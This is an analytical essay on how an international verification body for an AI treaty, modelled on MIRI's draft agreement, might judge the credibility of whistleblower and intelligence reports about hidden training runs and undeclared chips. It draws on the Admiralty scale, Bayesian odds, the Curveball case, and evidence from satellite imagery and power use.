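# How international bodies should judge the credibility of third-party reports on AI development

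## Third-party reports and the decisions they set off

An international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need a verification body, an organisation that checks whether the parties comply, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The body would learn some things from the parties' own declarations and some from its own monitoring, such as on-site inspections or data-centre logs. It would also receive third-party reports, which come neither from the accused state or company nor from the body's own monitoring. For example, an engineer might report that her employer never registered a computing hall, an intelligence service might hand over satellite images, a newspaper might publish a story about smuggled chips, or a company might accuse a competitor.

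Third-party reports can be true, mistaken or planted, and the possible responses range from a letter asking for an explanation to an airstrike. The officials who receive a report need a way to judge whether it is credible enough to act on, and which actions it can justify.

### What a limit on training would forbid

Developers make a modern AI model through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until the model performs better. One such process is called a training run. A run requires compute, the computing capacity used for AI, which is mostly specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

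Compute is convenient for a treaty to limit because the chips are expensive, frontier models need thousands of them, and few firms can make them. The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. For training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban threshold, a developer would have to open its code and data to review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate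 that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that companies had already completed by 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP.

The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to sit in a monitored facility. The limit is so low because larger groups could reach 10^24 FLOP much sooner. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, a thousand would need about 23 days, and ten thousand would need a little over two days. A hidden training run, meaning one that the agreement requires someone to declare but nobody has, therefore depends mostly on hidden chips and may be over quickly.

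Governments could also agree to monitor large training runs without capping their size. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, considers a US-China agreement under which both sides would declare these runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. The central violation there too would be failing to declare a run.

### Why declarations leave a gap

An inspector can check the entries in a declaration by counting chips and comparing logs with the stated workload, but the declaration won't show her a site that someone left out. For this reason, Scher and colleagues favor tracking down existing chips over waiting for owners to register them. They argue that some owners will refuse, and that the US and Chinese governments will each assume the other is hiding chips. Technical fixes have the same problem. Engineers are working on chips that could attest remotely to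 how their owners use them, but an owner whose chips nobody has located could skip the firmware update.

Remote monitoring helps with part of this, because a large cluster draws power, needs cooling and occupies a building. But the War on the Rocks article points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so detecting it does not show what the chips are being used for. Research is even harder to detect from outside. The MIRI draft also restricts work on more efficient training methods, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small project on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary hardware. The first evidence of such a project may well come from someone working on it.

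### What exists at the end of 2026

At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" for AI. Neither side specified which incidents would trigger its use or what information they would share through it, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US broadcaster VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to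 agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

The follow-up in November added little relevant to verification. Before leaving for China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue on testing practices and incident alerts, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts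 meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

None of these announcements gives anyone the power to inspect a data centre. An incident channel, as officials have described it, carries what a government chooses to disclose about problems it already knows of, so it is closer to declaration than to verification. An engineer with evidence of a hidden training run in either country would have no international office to take it to under these arrangements. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship can bear. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The path of a report through their draft is therefore hypothetical,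 although the draft sets it out fairly exactly.

### One report, from receipt to force

Suppose an engineer in a member state reports a hall with 10,000 undeclared AI chips. Under Article X of the draft, her report goes to the Information Consolidation division of the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's verification body. The division runs confidential channels, which can be anonymous if the sender wishes, and also receives whatever the parties' intelligence services decide to share. Much of that will come from national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. Scher and colleagues did not give the body its own intelligence service because they thought one would be unprecedented, and unnecessary given how strongly states already want to watch each other. The staff must protect the engineer's identity, but they must also pass everything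 they receive, unfiltered, to the United States and China for those countries' separate verification efforts. If the hall is in either country, that country's government will be among the first to see the report.

The mildest response to a report is to ask for clarification. Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern with another, even about an ambiguous situation. The other party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suspect that even five may be too slow for AI. The calculation above supports this, since 10,000 chips could take a training run past the banned threshold before the clarification was due. The report doesn't have to pass a credibility test at this stage, but a government has to take it up because the engineer cannot start the procedure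 herself.

The next step is a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation. A party can request one, with or without asking its question first, or the division's own analysis can prompt one. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides whether to hold it. Inspectors may go in "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities", and the Council can also ask for more information or drop the matter. Once the Council calls for an inspection (by consensus, so either country can block it), the host state must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. If a party asks its question first, the time limits add up to six days, five for the answer and one for access, plus the Council's deliberations, for which Articles X and XI set no deadline.

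Inspections are also scarce, since a party has to accept at most 20 a year on its territory unless the Council changes the number. The War on the Rocks article traces limits like this to the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators argued about how many sites inspectors could visit. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, other disagreements also remained, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Each inspection offered some assurance but also an opportunity to spy. An AI body limited to 20 visits would face a similar tradeoff each time it chose which report to follow up.

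If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Article XI does not specify how sure the Council must be before it finds a violation.

Article XII also permits a state to take Protective Actions on its own, without waiting for a finding, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement or imminently intends to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for the Council's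 ruling, but they accept that no agreement can force states to do so.

### Three decisions on one word

Three decisions in the draft depend on whether something is "credible": whom to protect, when to inspect, and when a state may use force. A whistleblower is protected from retaliation if they bring "credible information" about a violation in good faith.

Who judges credibility depends on the decision. The Executive Council judges before an inspection, while a single government judges before a strike and its rivals can object only later. For whistleblowers, the draft does not specify who judges. Since every party has a duty to prevent retaliation, the government that the engineer has accused may be the one deciding whether her information was credible enough to protect her.

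The draft also doesn't define "credible". Article II has 20 definitions, some of them very exact. For example, machines in separate housings can count as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. But it doesn't define "credible", "information" or "evidence", and Articles X and XII use "credible" without explaining it. A reader therefore can't tell whether the "credible evidence" needed for force is meant to be stronger than the "credible information" needed for an inspection. A parallel version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, differs in some respects, such as letting a majority of the Council approve an inspection. But its *Article X* has the same phrase, and its *Article II* doesn't define the word either. MIRI's later *Summary* still refers readers to the November 2025 text for the details.

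"Credible" may be left vague simply because the text is unfinished. Scher and colleagues call it an illustration and expect annexes to fill in much of the detail. But they defend their numerical limits by arguing that numbers prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". The same disputes could arise over "credible", and a military strike may depend on how that word is interpreted.

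The engineer's case shows why one unstated standard will not work for all three decisions. She saw the chips but not what they were running. If a single standard treated her report as credible, a foreign government could cite it as grounds for an attack, and if it didn't, she would have no protection until she could prove something she was never in a position to observe. The stakes are higher still because, under Article II, unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government with credible evidence of a large hidden run would therefore not need evidence of what its operators intended.

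Anyone running this procedure would need to know which facts about the source and the claim should count towards a report's credibility. They would also need to know how credible a report must be before officials take a given decision, which lawyers call a standard of proof. These criteria could be written into the treaty or into procedural rules that a body adopts under it. Treaty text binds the parties and can be changed only by amendment, while a body can revise its own rules without one. The MIRI draft partly allows for the second option. The head of the Coalition Technical Body may propose changes to technical definitions and protocols to implement a list of articles, which includes Article X, on whistleblowers and inspections, but not Article XII, on force.

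## What makes a report credible

An official who calls the engineer's report of 10,000 undeclared chips "credible" might mean that the engineer is trustworthy, that the story is probably true, that the attached photographs are genuine, or that the alleged facts would violate the agreement if true. A report can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others, so a verification body has to assess each one separately.

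### Reliability, credibility, authenticity and relevance

Source reliability is how far the body can trust a source, given her access, record and motives. Information credibility is how likely a particular claim is to be true, given its content and any other evidence. Suppose a source whose earlier disclosures all checked out now reports that a company used more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model over a weekend on 16 H100s. That much computation would take 16 H100s about four years, so despite her good record, she has misunderstood something or somebody has misled her.

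A believable claim can also come from a bad source. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies thought that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, mostly because an informant code-named Curveball had described them. Aftergood (2006), in *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, reports that American contractors had replicated the alleged Iraqi design and found that it worked, a detail that the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg noticed in the official inquiry's report. The test showed only that such a laboratory was possible, and the allegation that Iraq had them was false. Someone who knows the AI industry could likewise make up a claim about a hidden data centre and give it a plausible power supply and cooling system.

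A document, image or recording is authentic if it is what it purports to be, with the stated author and date and no later alterations. An authentic document may still be irrelevant or contain false claims. An authentic invoice for 10,000 chips shows that somebody sold them, but it is no evidence of a violation if the chips went to a hall that the owner had declared. An authentic memo could contain a manager's boast about a training run that never happened. A forgery, such as the letters about uranium from Niger that the International Atomic Energy Agency exposed in 2003, is a serious warning about whoever supplied it. But it doesn't prove that the document's claims are false, because people sometimes fabricate support for things they correctly believe.

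A report's relevance depends on which rule someone is accused of breaking. An engineer might prove with genuine logs that her employer secretly carried out a training run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires no permission for a run that small, so the company would not have broken any limit on training. The report of 10,000 undeclared chips is relevant to two rules. It is only weak evidence of a hidden training run, but it bears directly on the rule that large groups of chips must sit in monitored facilities. A single overall grade would hide this difference, so officials would do better to grade the report separately for each possible breach.

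### The Admiralty scale

Intelligence services have graded sources and claims separately since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised the Admiralty scale. NATO later adopted the scale, which gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its information. The table condenses NATO's 2003 wording, which Valentina Dragos reproduced in an online forum.

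| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly from a different source than existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but independence is not guaranteed |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasionally used before, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
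| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: not used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for comparison |

Officers must choose the letter and the number independently, so they may rate one report from a usually reliable source B2 and another B6. The scale does not cover authenticity, and officers must judge relevance separately.

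NATO's letter grades for sources rest entirely on past performance, so they work badly for whistleblowers, though they suit an agent whom a service has run for years. Most people who report an employer do so once in their lives, so nearly all of them would get an F. That grade means only that the source has no record, but it is easy to read as worse than E because it comes last. An engineer with a badge for the building and a stranger repeating a rumour would both get an F, even though only the engineer had access.

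The numerical grades have a different problem, because 4 and 5 go to information that conflicts with earlier reports or with the target's established behaviour. If a state has kept the agreement for six years, the first report of a breach conflicts with that pattern almost by definition, and an officer following the text would mark it "doubtful". Past compliance is a real reason to doubt the report, but the body exists largely to detect when compliance ends.

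More usefully, grade 1 requires certainty that the new information comes from a different source than the existing information, so an officer who can't rule out a common source can give it a 2 at best. The grades therefore distinguish corroboration from repetition, at least on paper.

### How officers have used the scale

The evidence on how people apply these grades is mostly old and American. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the ratings that officers gave to reports during a US Army field exercise with a computerised command system. Samet (1975) summarises their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the rated reports, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on). A1 and B2 together made up 80%, and B2 alone made up 74%, so a commander could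 learn very little from seeing a B2.

Officers can have good reason to give matching grades. Good sources tend to supply true information, and as Samet points out, when an officer knows nothing else about a claim, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether it is true. But the number then adds nothing to the letter. The exercise itself may also have produced some of the clustering. *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969) notes that exercise scripts of the time rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, which are the ones most likely to deserve an A5 or an E1. In 2019, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel suggested another explanation, that B2 is the safest grade for the officer who gives it because it presents the information as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical. They also criticised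 the grades' criteria as imprecise.

Better instructions did not help much. Ringel and colleagues describe two flow charts of yes-or-no questions meant to lead officers to the right grade. Officers who had the charts were neither faster nor more accurate than those who didn't, and the researchers concluded that an intelligence officer had no time for a two-part rating even with the steps laid out. In a related study that Samet cites, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors about the number roughly half the time and about the letter much less often.

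Samet then tested how officers read the grades by having 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course complete the same written tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 because some of their answers were incoherent. In one task, the captains saw pairs of reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and chose the more likely attack. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they assigned probabilities instead, a drop of two letters had about the same effect as a drop of one number. On average, they gave an E1 report, which comes from an "unreliable" source but has been confirmed by other sources, about a 75% chance of being true.

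Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent, as the Army manual required. The other 27 assumed that a good letter went with a good number. The captains also differed widely on what each grade meant. For "fairly reliable", their estimates of the chance that a report was true ran from 40% to 80%, and for "not usually reliable" from 15% to 70%. They mostly agreed on the order of the grades, so the scale may work for sorting reports into a queue. It works much less well if one officer assigns the grade and another has to use it to decide whether to send inspectors.

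Newer experiments support some of the criticism, but whether conflicting codes confuse people is unsettled. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked small groups of analysts to judge the same codes twice. Their answers were less stable when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5, than when they agreed, as in A1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, using a different measure of error, and didn't find this effect. Among the analysts, answers were least stable when the letter and number agreed. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the earlier result came from the scoring formula.

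Another of their results matters more to treaty drafters. When Kelly and colleagues asked analysts how trustworthy a piece of information was, they rated an A5 above an E1. When asked how likely the information was to be accurate, they rated the E1 above the A5. The difference for accuracy was small, and it disappeared for milder conflicts such as A3 against C1. Kelly and colleagues did not ask whether information was "credible", the word on which the MIRI draft relies, but council members reading that word could easily divide in the same way, with some judging the source and others the claim.

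Samet recommended replacing the two ratings with a single estimate of the chance that a report is true, based on everything the officer knows. The source's record would still count, and the service would update it separately. To make the estimate, an officer needs a way to combine the source, the claim and the other evidence.

### What one report adds to the odds

Probability theory supplies a rule for this, Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 1 in 200 chance is odds of 1 to 199. The rule is:

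posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely the violation was before the report arrived, based on how often such violations occur in comparable cases (the base rate). The likelihood ratio is the probability that the body would receive this report if the violation were real, divided by the probability that the body would receive it if the violation were not. The posterior odds describe how likely the violation is after the report arrives.

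Suppose that 50 of 10,000 data centres contain a hidden training run. An employee reports a hidden run at 40% of those 50 sites, and someone also reports one at 2% of the other sites, because of a grudge, say, or a misread purchase order. A report is then 20 times as likely at a site with a hidden run as at a site without one (a likelihood ratio of 20). The body will receive 20 true reports from the 50 sites and 199 false ones from the other 9,950, so about 9% of the reports will be true.

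A witness who gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the violation is real, has a likelihood ratio of only 19. One report from this witness raises the chance of a violation from 0.5% to 9%, and cuts the list of suspect sites from 10,000 to 219. Most people would probably guess a much higher chance than 9%. It is low because innocent sites are so much more common than guilty ones that most reports are false, even though the witness is rarely wrong.

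Suppose a second person reports the same site, independently of the first and again with a ratio of 20. The odds become 400 to 199, a probability of about 67%. In the imaginary population, 8 guilty sites and about 4 innocent ones would produce both reports.

The answer changes if the second report comes from the same source as the first. A newspaper might interview the engineer who has already written to the body, and print what she says. If it would be equally likely to print the story whether or not she was right, the article has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays near 9%. If the newspaper checks her account, and would print 60% of true stories but only 20% of false ones, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises to about 23%. How much the article adds depends on the checking the journalists did, which officials can ask them about.

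Two people can also make the same mistake. If both engineers watched the same crates arrive and wrongly assumed that they held AI chips, neither report would correct the other. The engineers would still count as separate sources under NATO's grade 1, but the 67% figure depends on the stronger condition that one person's error doesn't make the other's more likely.

People find this hard to apply even when the overlap is obvious. In an experiment published in 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin studied people using analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts list rival explanations and mark how well each piece of evidence fits them. Users tended to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and making the redundancy more obvious strengthened this tendency.

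A source's motives also affect the likelihood ratio. A company that gains from an inspection of its competitor has a reason to accuse it whether or not the accusation is true, which raises the chance that an innocent site is reported. If that chance were 10% instead of 2%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 4, and the probability that a reported site is hiding a run would fall from 9% to 2%. The company might still be right, and it might know more about chip purchases than anyone else, but its accusation is weaker evidence. With the original numbers, the absence of a report also lowers the probability that a site is hiding a run, from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

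### Curveball

The most damaging recent failure to separate repetition from corroboration concerned Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories. The source, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi defector, described as a chemical engineer by the commission that investigated the affair for the US president. German intelligence controlled him, and the CIA never had access to him. According to *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times article on the commission's report, the Germans passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency, a Pentagon service, which sent out "almost 100 reports" from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

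A hundred reports from one man look like a large body of evidence, but treating them as independent can badly inflate an estimate. Suppose each report had been almost worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. An analyst who applied the formula to each one separately would multiply the odds by 1.1 a hundred times, or by nearly 14,000 in total. That would raise a base rate of 1 in 200 to about 99%. As far as anyone knows, no analyst did this calculation, but a thick file can have a similar effect on a reader who doesn't check how many separate sources the reports came from. Further reports from the same person add evidence only if they contain a new detail that someone can check.

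In Curveball's case hardly anyone checked. According to findings excerpted by OnTheIssues, the commission said that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not even try to validate him, and called this a major failure. It also found that signs of trouble appeared well before the US agencies' joint estimate of October 2002, but that analysts resisted them because they were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported their assumptions. The agencies had gone from saying in the late 1990s that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying in the 2002 estimate that it had them, and they relied mainly on Curveball for what they said about mobile laboratories.

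Iraq had failed to account fully for stocks it had once declared, so the analysts had fair reason to start out thinking it very likely still had them. But analysts who believe a source because his account fits what they already think, and then become surer because of that account, are counting the same evidence twice.

Information about the source of Curveball's claims was also lost as they were passed up to senior officials. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, both official US investigations concluded that this part of his speech rested on CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from Curveball. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, says he didn't know before the speech that some of the material came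 from a likely fabricator, and that he would never have let Powell use it if he had. Some testimony to the commission suggested otherwise. In either case, listeners in the Security Council could not tell how many sources supported the claim.

The AI body in the MIRI draft could face the same problem in a worse form, because the intelligence services that supplied it would guard the identity of their informants. If Germany and the United States had each sent such a body a summary of Curveball's claims with his identity removed, its staff would have had reports from two respected governments and no way to tell that both came from one man. To avoid this, the staff need each service to tell them whether its report could share an origin with any other. The services could do this without naming informants to the staff, perhaps by letting a trusted official compare the sources in confidence. If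 a service won't answer, the staff can't treat its report as independent and should count it as adding little.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Critics could object that the calculation above uses invented numbers. No agreement limits training runs, so there is no record of violations from which to estimate how often states would cheat. Nobody knows how often engineers would report real violations or mistakenly report ones that never happened. Critics could also say that the result is itself a guess that looks more precise than it is, and that officials who want an inspection can choose inputs that justify one.

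The objection is right about the inputs. Officials can still work with ranges, however, and see which conclusions survive.

| Base rate | One report, ratio 5 | One report, ratio 20 | Two independent reports, ratio 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 29% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.5% | 9% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 51% | 95% |

Nowhere in this range does a single report make a violation close to certain. Someone who claims that it does has to defend a higher base rate or a much better source, and can no longer rely on the word "credible". A second independent report makes a large difference in every row, so effort spent on finding one, or on finding out whether two reports really have separate origins, is probably worth more than further argument about the first source's character. (How high the probability should be before officials act is a different question, and it depends on what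 they propose to do.)

The ranges also show what people disagree about. Suppose American officials think a Chinese data centre has a 1 in 20 chance of hiding a run, while Chinese officials think the chance is 1 in 1,000. Given the same report with a ratio of 20, the Americans should raise their estimate to 51% and the Chinese to 2%. Both sides have reasoned correctly. They disagree because they view China's government differently, so more questions about the engineer's honesty won't resolve the disagreement. Without numbers, they would probably seem to be disagreeing about whether the engineer is believable.

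The estimates may also improve over time. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, discusses a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. Nobody can tell from that one battle whether his judgement was poor or he was unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many predictions and check whether generals win about 70% of the battles to which they gave that chance. A verification body could do the same if its staff wrote down a probability before each inspection, but not if they only marked reports "credible".

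This would be slow, though. Say the staff put the chance of a violation at 10% for each of 20 sites, and inspectors find nothing at any of them. That would happen about one time in eight even if the staff's estimates were right, so a year of finding nothing is only mild evidence that they are too suspicious. Inspectors can also miss things, and an owner may have moved the chips before the inspectors arrived, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the report was false. And the body would mostly inspect sites it already suspected, so it would learn little about the others.

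Deception is harder for this approach to handle. The ratio of 20 was based on the assumption that grudges and mistakes produce false reports at a steady rate. But a government that wants to embarrass a rival can study what the body finds convincing and supply it, including a second source who appears unconnected to the first. If the body became known for acting on two independent reports, fabricated pairs would become more common, and a pair would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. Explicit estimates don't prevent this, but they let the staff lower the ratio for a class of reports once they catch someone planting one, and review earlier cases that depended on the old ratio.

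## What a report about hidden training or compute can show

Someone who reports a hidden training run has usually seen only part of it, such as crates of chips, an electricity bill or a slide from a meeting. Officials have to accept five claims before they can conclude that there was a violation: the chips exist, they are at the site in question, they are running, they are training a model rather than answering users' requests with a finished one, and the run exceeds the limit.

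An official who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure that all five are true. Some accusations depend on fewer claims. To show a breach of the MIRI draft's hardware rule, the engineer who reported 10,000 undeclared chips needs to be right only that the chips exist and that they are in the hall. At 80% for each claim, officials would be 64% sure of both. If an agreement required governments to declare large training runs but didn't restrict hardware, officials with the same report would have to establish three more claims. Drafters who expect to rely on third-party reports therefore have a good reason to limit hardware as well as training.

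A report's value also depends on whether the verification body already knows about the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes the unaccounted-for use of known data centres from the use of hidden ones. A report on a known site has to show what the chips were used for, since nobody disputes that they are there. If the site is hidden, a report may be useful even if it gives only the location.

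### From chips to a training run

Sales and customs records are the best evidence that the chips exist. A purchase of 10,000 chips leaves invoices, shipping records and large bank transfers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments look for sudden imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. It says such a surge would indicate non-compliance, which seems too strong, because the surplus could also be a distributor's stock or equipment for a data hall that its owner plans to declare when it opens.

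Analysts can also estimate the maximum number of chips a manufacturer could make. AI chips need special fast memory that few firms can produce, so the memory supply limits how many chips can be finished. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, used this limit to estimate the output of Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips. It calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. An official could use such an estimate to reject an accusation involving more chips than anyone could have made, but not to find out who has the chips that were made.

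Delivery notes, serial numbers in a photograph, and accounts from the people who installed the racks can tie chips to a particular building. Satellite images provide less direct evidence, because the chips are indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But a building with all three features might hold ordinary servers, or its chips might not have been installed yet.

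Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so power and heat are the main physical evidence that they are running. Epoch AI's analysts sometimes use thermal images from drones to work out whether a site is operating. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the energy that reaches a site into an estimate of the FLOP performed there. The conversion is rough, partly because newer chips do more computation with the same energy, and Wasil and colleagues accept that it may catch only large violations. Even an accurate figure could have an innocent explanation, since the owner might be testing new hardware at full load, or the building might house another industry that needs a lot of power.

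It is much harder to establish from outside that the chips are training a model. Epoch AI counts a site as an AI data centre whether its owner uses it to experiment on models, train them or deploy them, so a listing in its database doesn't show which of these is happening. Power use can differ between training and deployment, because the chips in a training run work in step while demand from users rises and falls over the day. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that telling workloads apart by measurements like power consumption will be difficult if a state is trying to mislead the observer. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which third parties lack, and could record what known workloads look like on those chips.

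Network traffic would be more informative. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, while a chatbot only has to receive questions and send back text. Because the difference is so large, Scher and Thiergart propose using it to limit training. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other, but its connection to everything else would be too slow to carry the corrections and still fast enough for text. But outsiders can't see the traffic between chips. At best they might learn that little data enters or leaves the building, which would suggest that the site isn't serving the public. It wouldn't show that the site is training a model, because the owner might be running scientific simulations or using an existing model for its own research.

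Training has also become harder to distinguish from serving. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that most of the time in this stage is now spent generating attempts rather than updating parameters. The chips are then doing much the same work as when they answer customers, so even good measurements of power and traffic might not show whether they are being used for training or serving.

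Evidence of what the chips were doing therefore has to come from people or documents. An engineer who managed the software that assigns jobs to chips could provide it, and so could a colleague who saw the training logs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly think that states can use their own satellites and spies to learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in compute and power, but can't reliably obtain detailed knowledge of its computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to six stronger layers of verification. Three of those layers are technical and would need devices in or next to the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, and they describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

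A hall that is certainly training models may still be under the limit. Large training runs often achieve between 30% and 50% of the chips' peak speed. At 40%, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. If the engineer's 10,000 chips trained models for two weeks, they performed about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the 10^24 at which the MIRI draft bans a run. But developers also use their chips to try out ideas on smaller models, and Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a model's development. A fifth of 4.8 × 10^24 is just under 10^24, and a run of that size would have needed approval but would not have broken the ban. To determine whether the company broke the ban, officials have to find out how the owner divided the chips' time, which they can't learn from a power meter.

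### Which reports satellites can test

Twenty-nine thousand chip-days could come from a small data hall running for a month or a very large one running for a few hours. The difference affects what overhead imagery can show, because the number of chips determines how much power and cooling the site needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including the rest of the server, the network and the building's cooling brings the total to roughly 1.6 kilowatts per chip, based on the proportions Epoch AI assumes when it has no better data.

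| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips | Time at 40% of peak | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.6 MW |
| 10^24 | 10,000 | 3 days | 16 MW |
| 10^24 | 100,000 | 7 hours | 160 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 145 days | 160 MW |

These figures are approximate, but the first and last rows differ so much that small errors hardly matter. A load of 1.6 megawatts is about what 1,300 American homes use, and many ordinary buildings draw that much. A 160-megawatt site uses as much power as 130,000 homes and will almost always need its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment.

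The Federation of American Scientists limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. Epoch AI also warns that its searches may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts can power about 30,000 chips.

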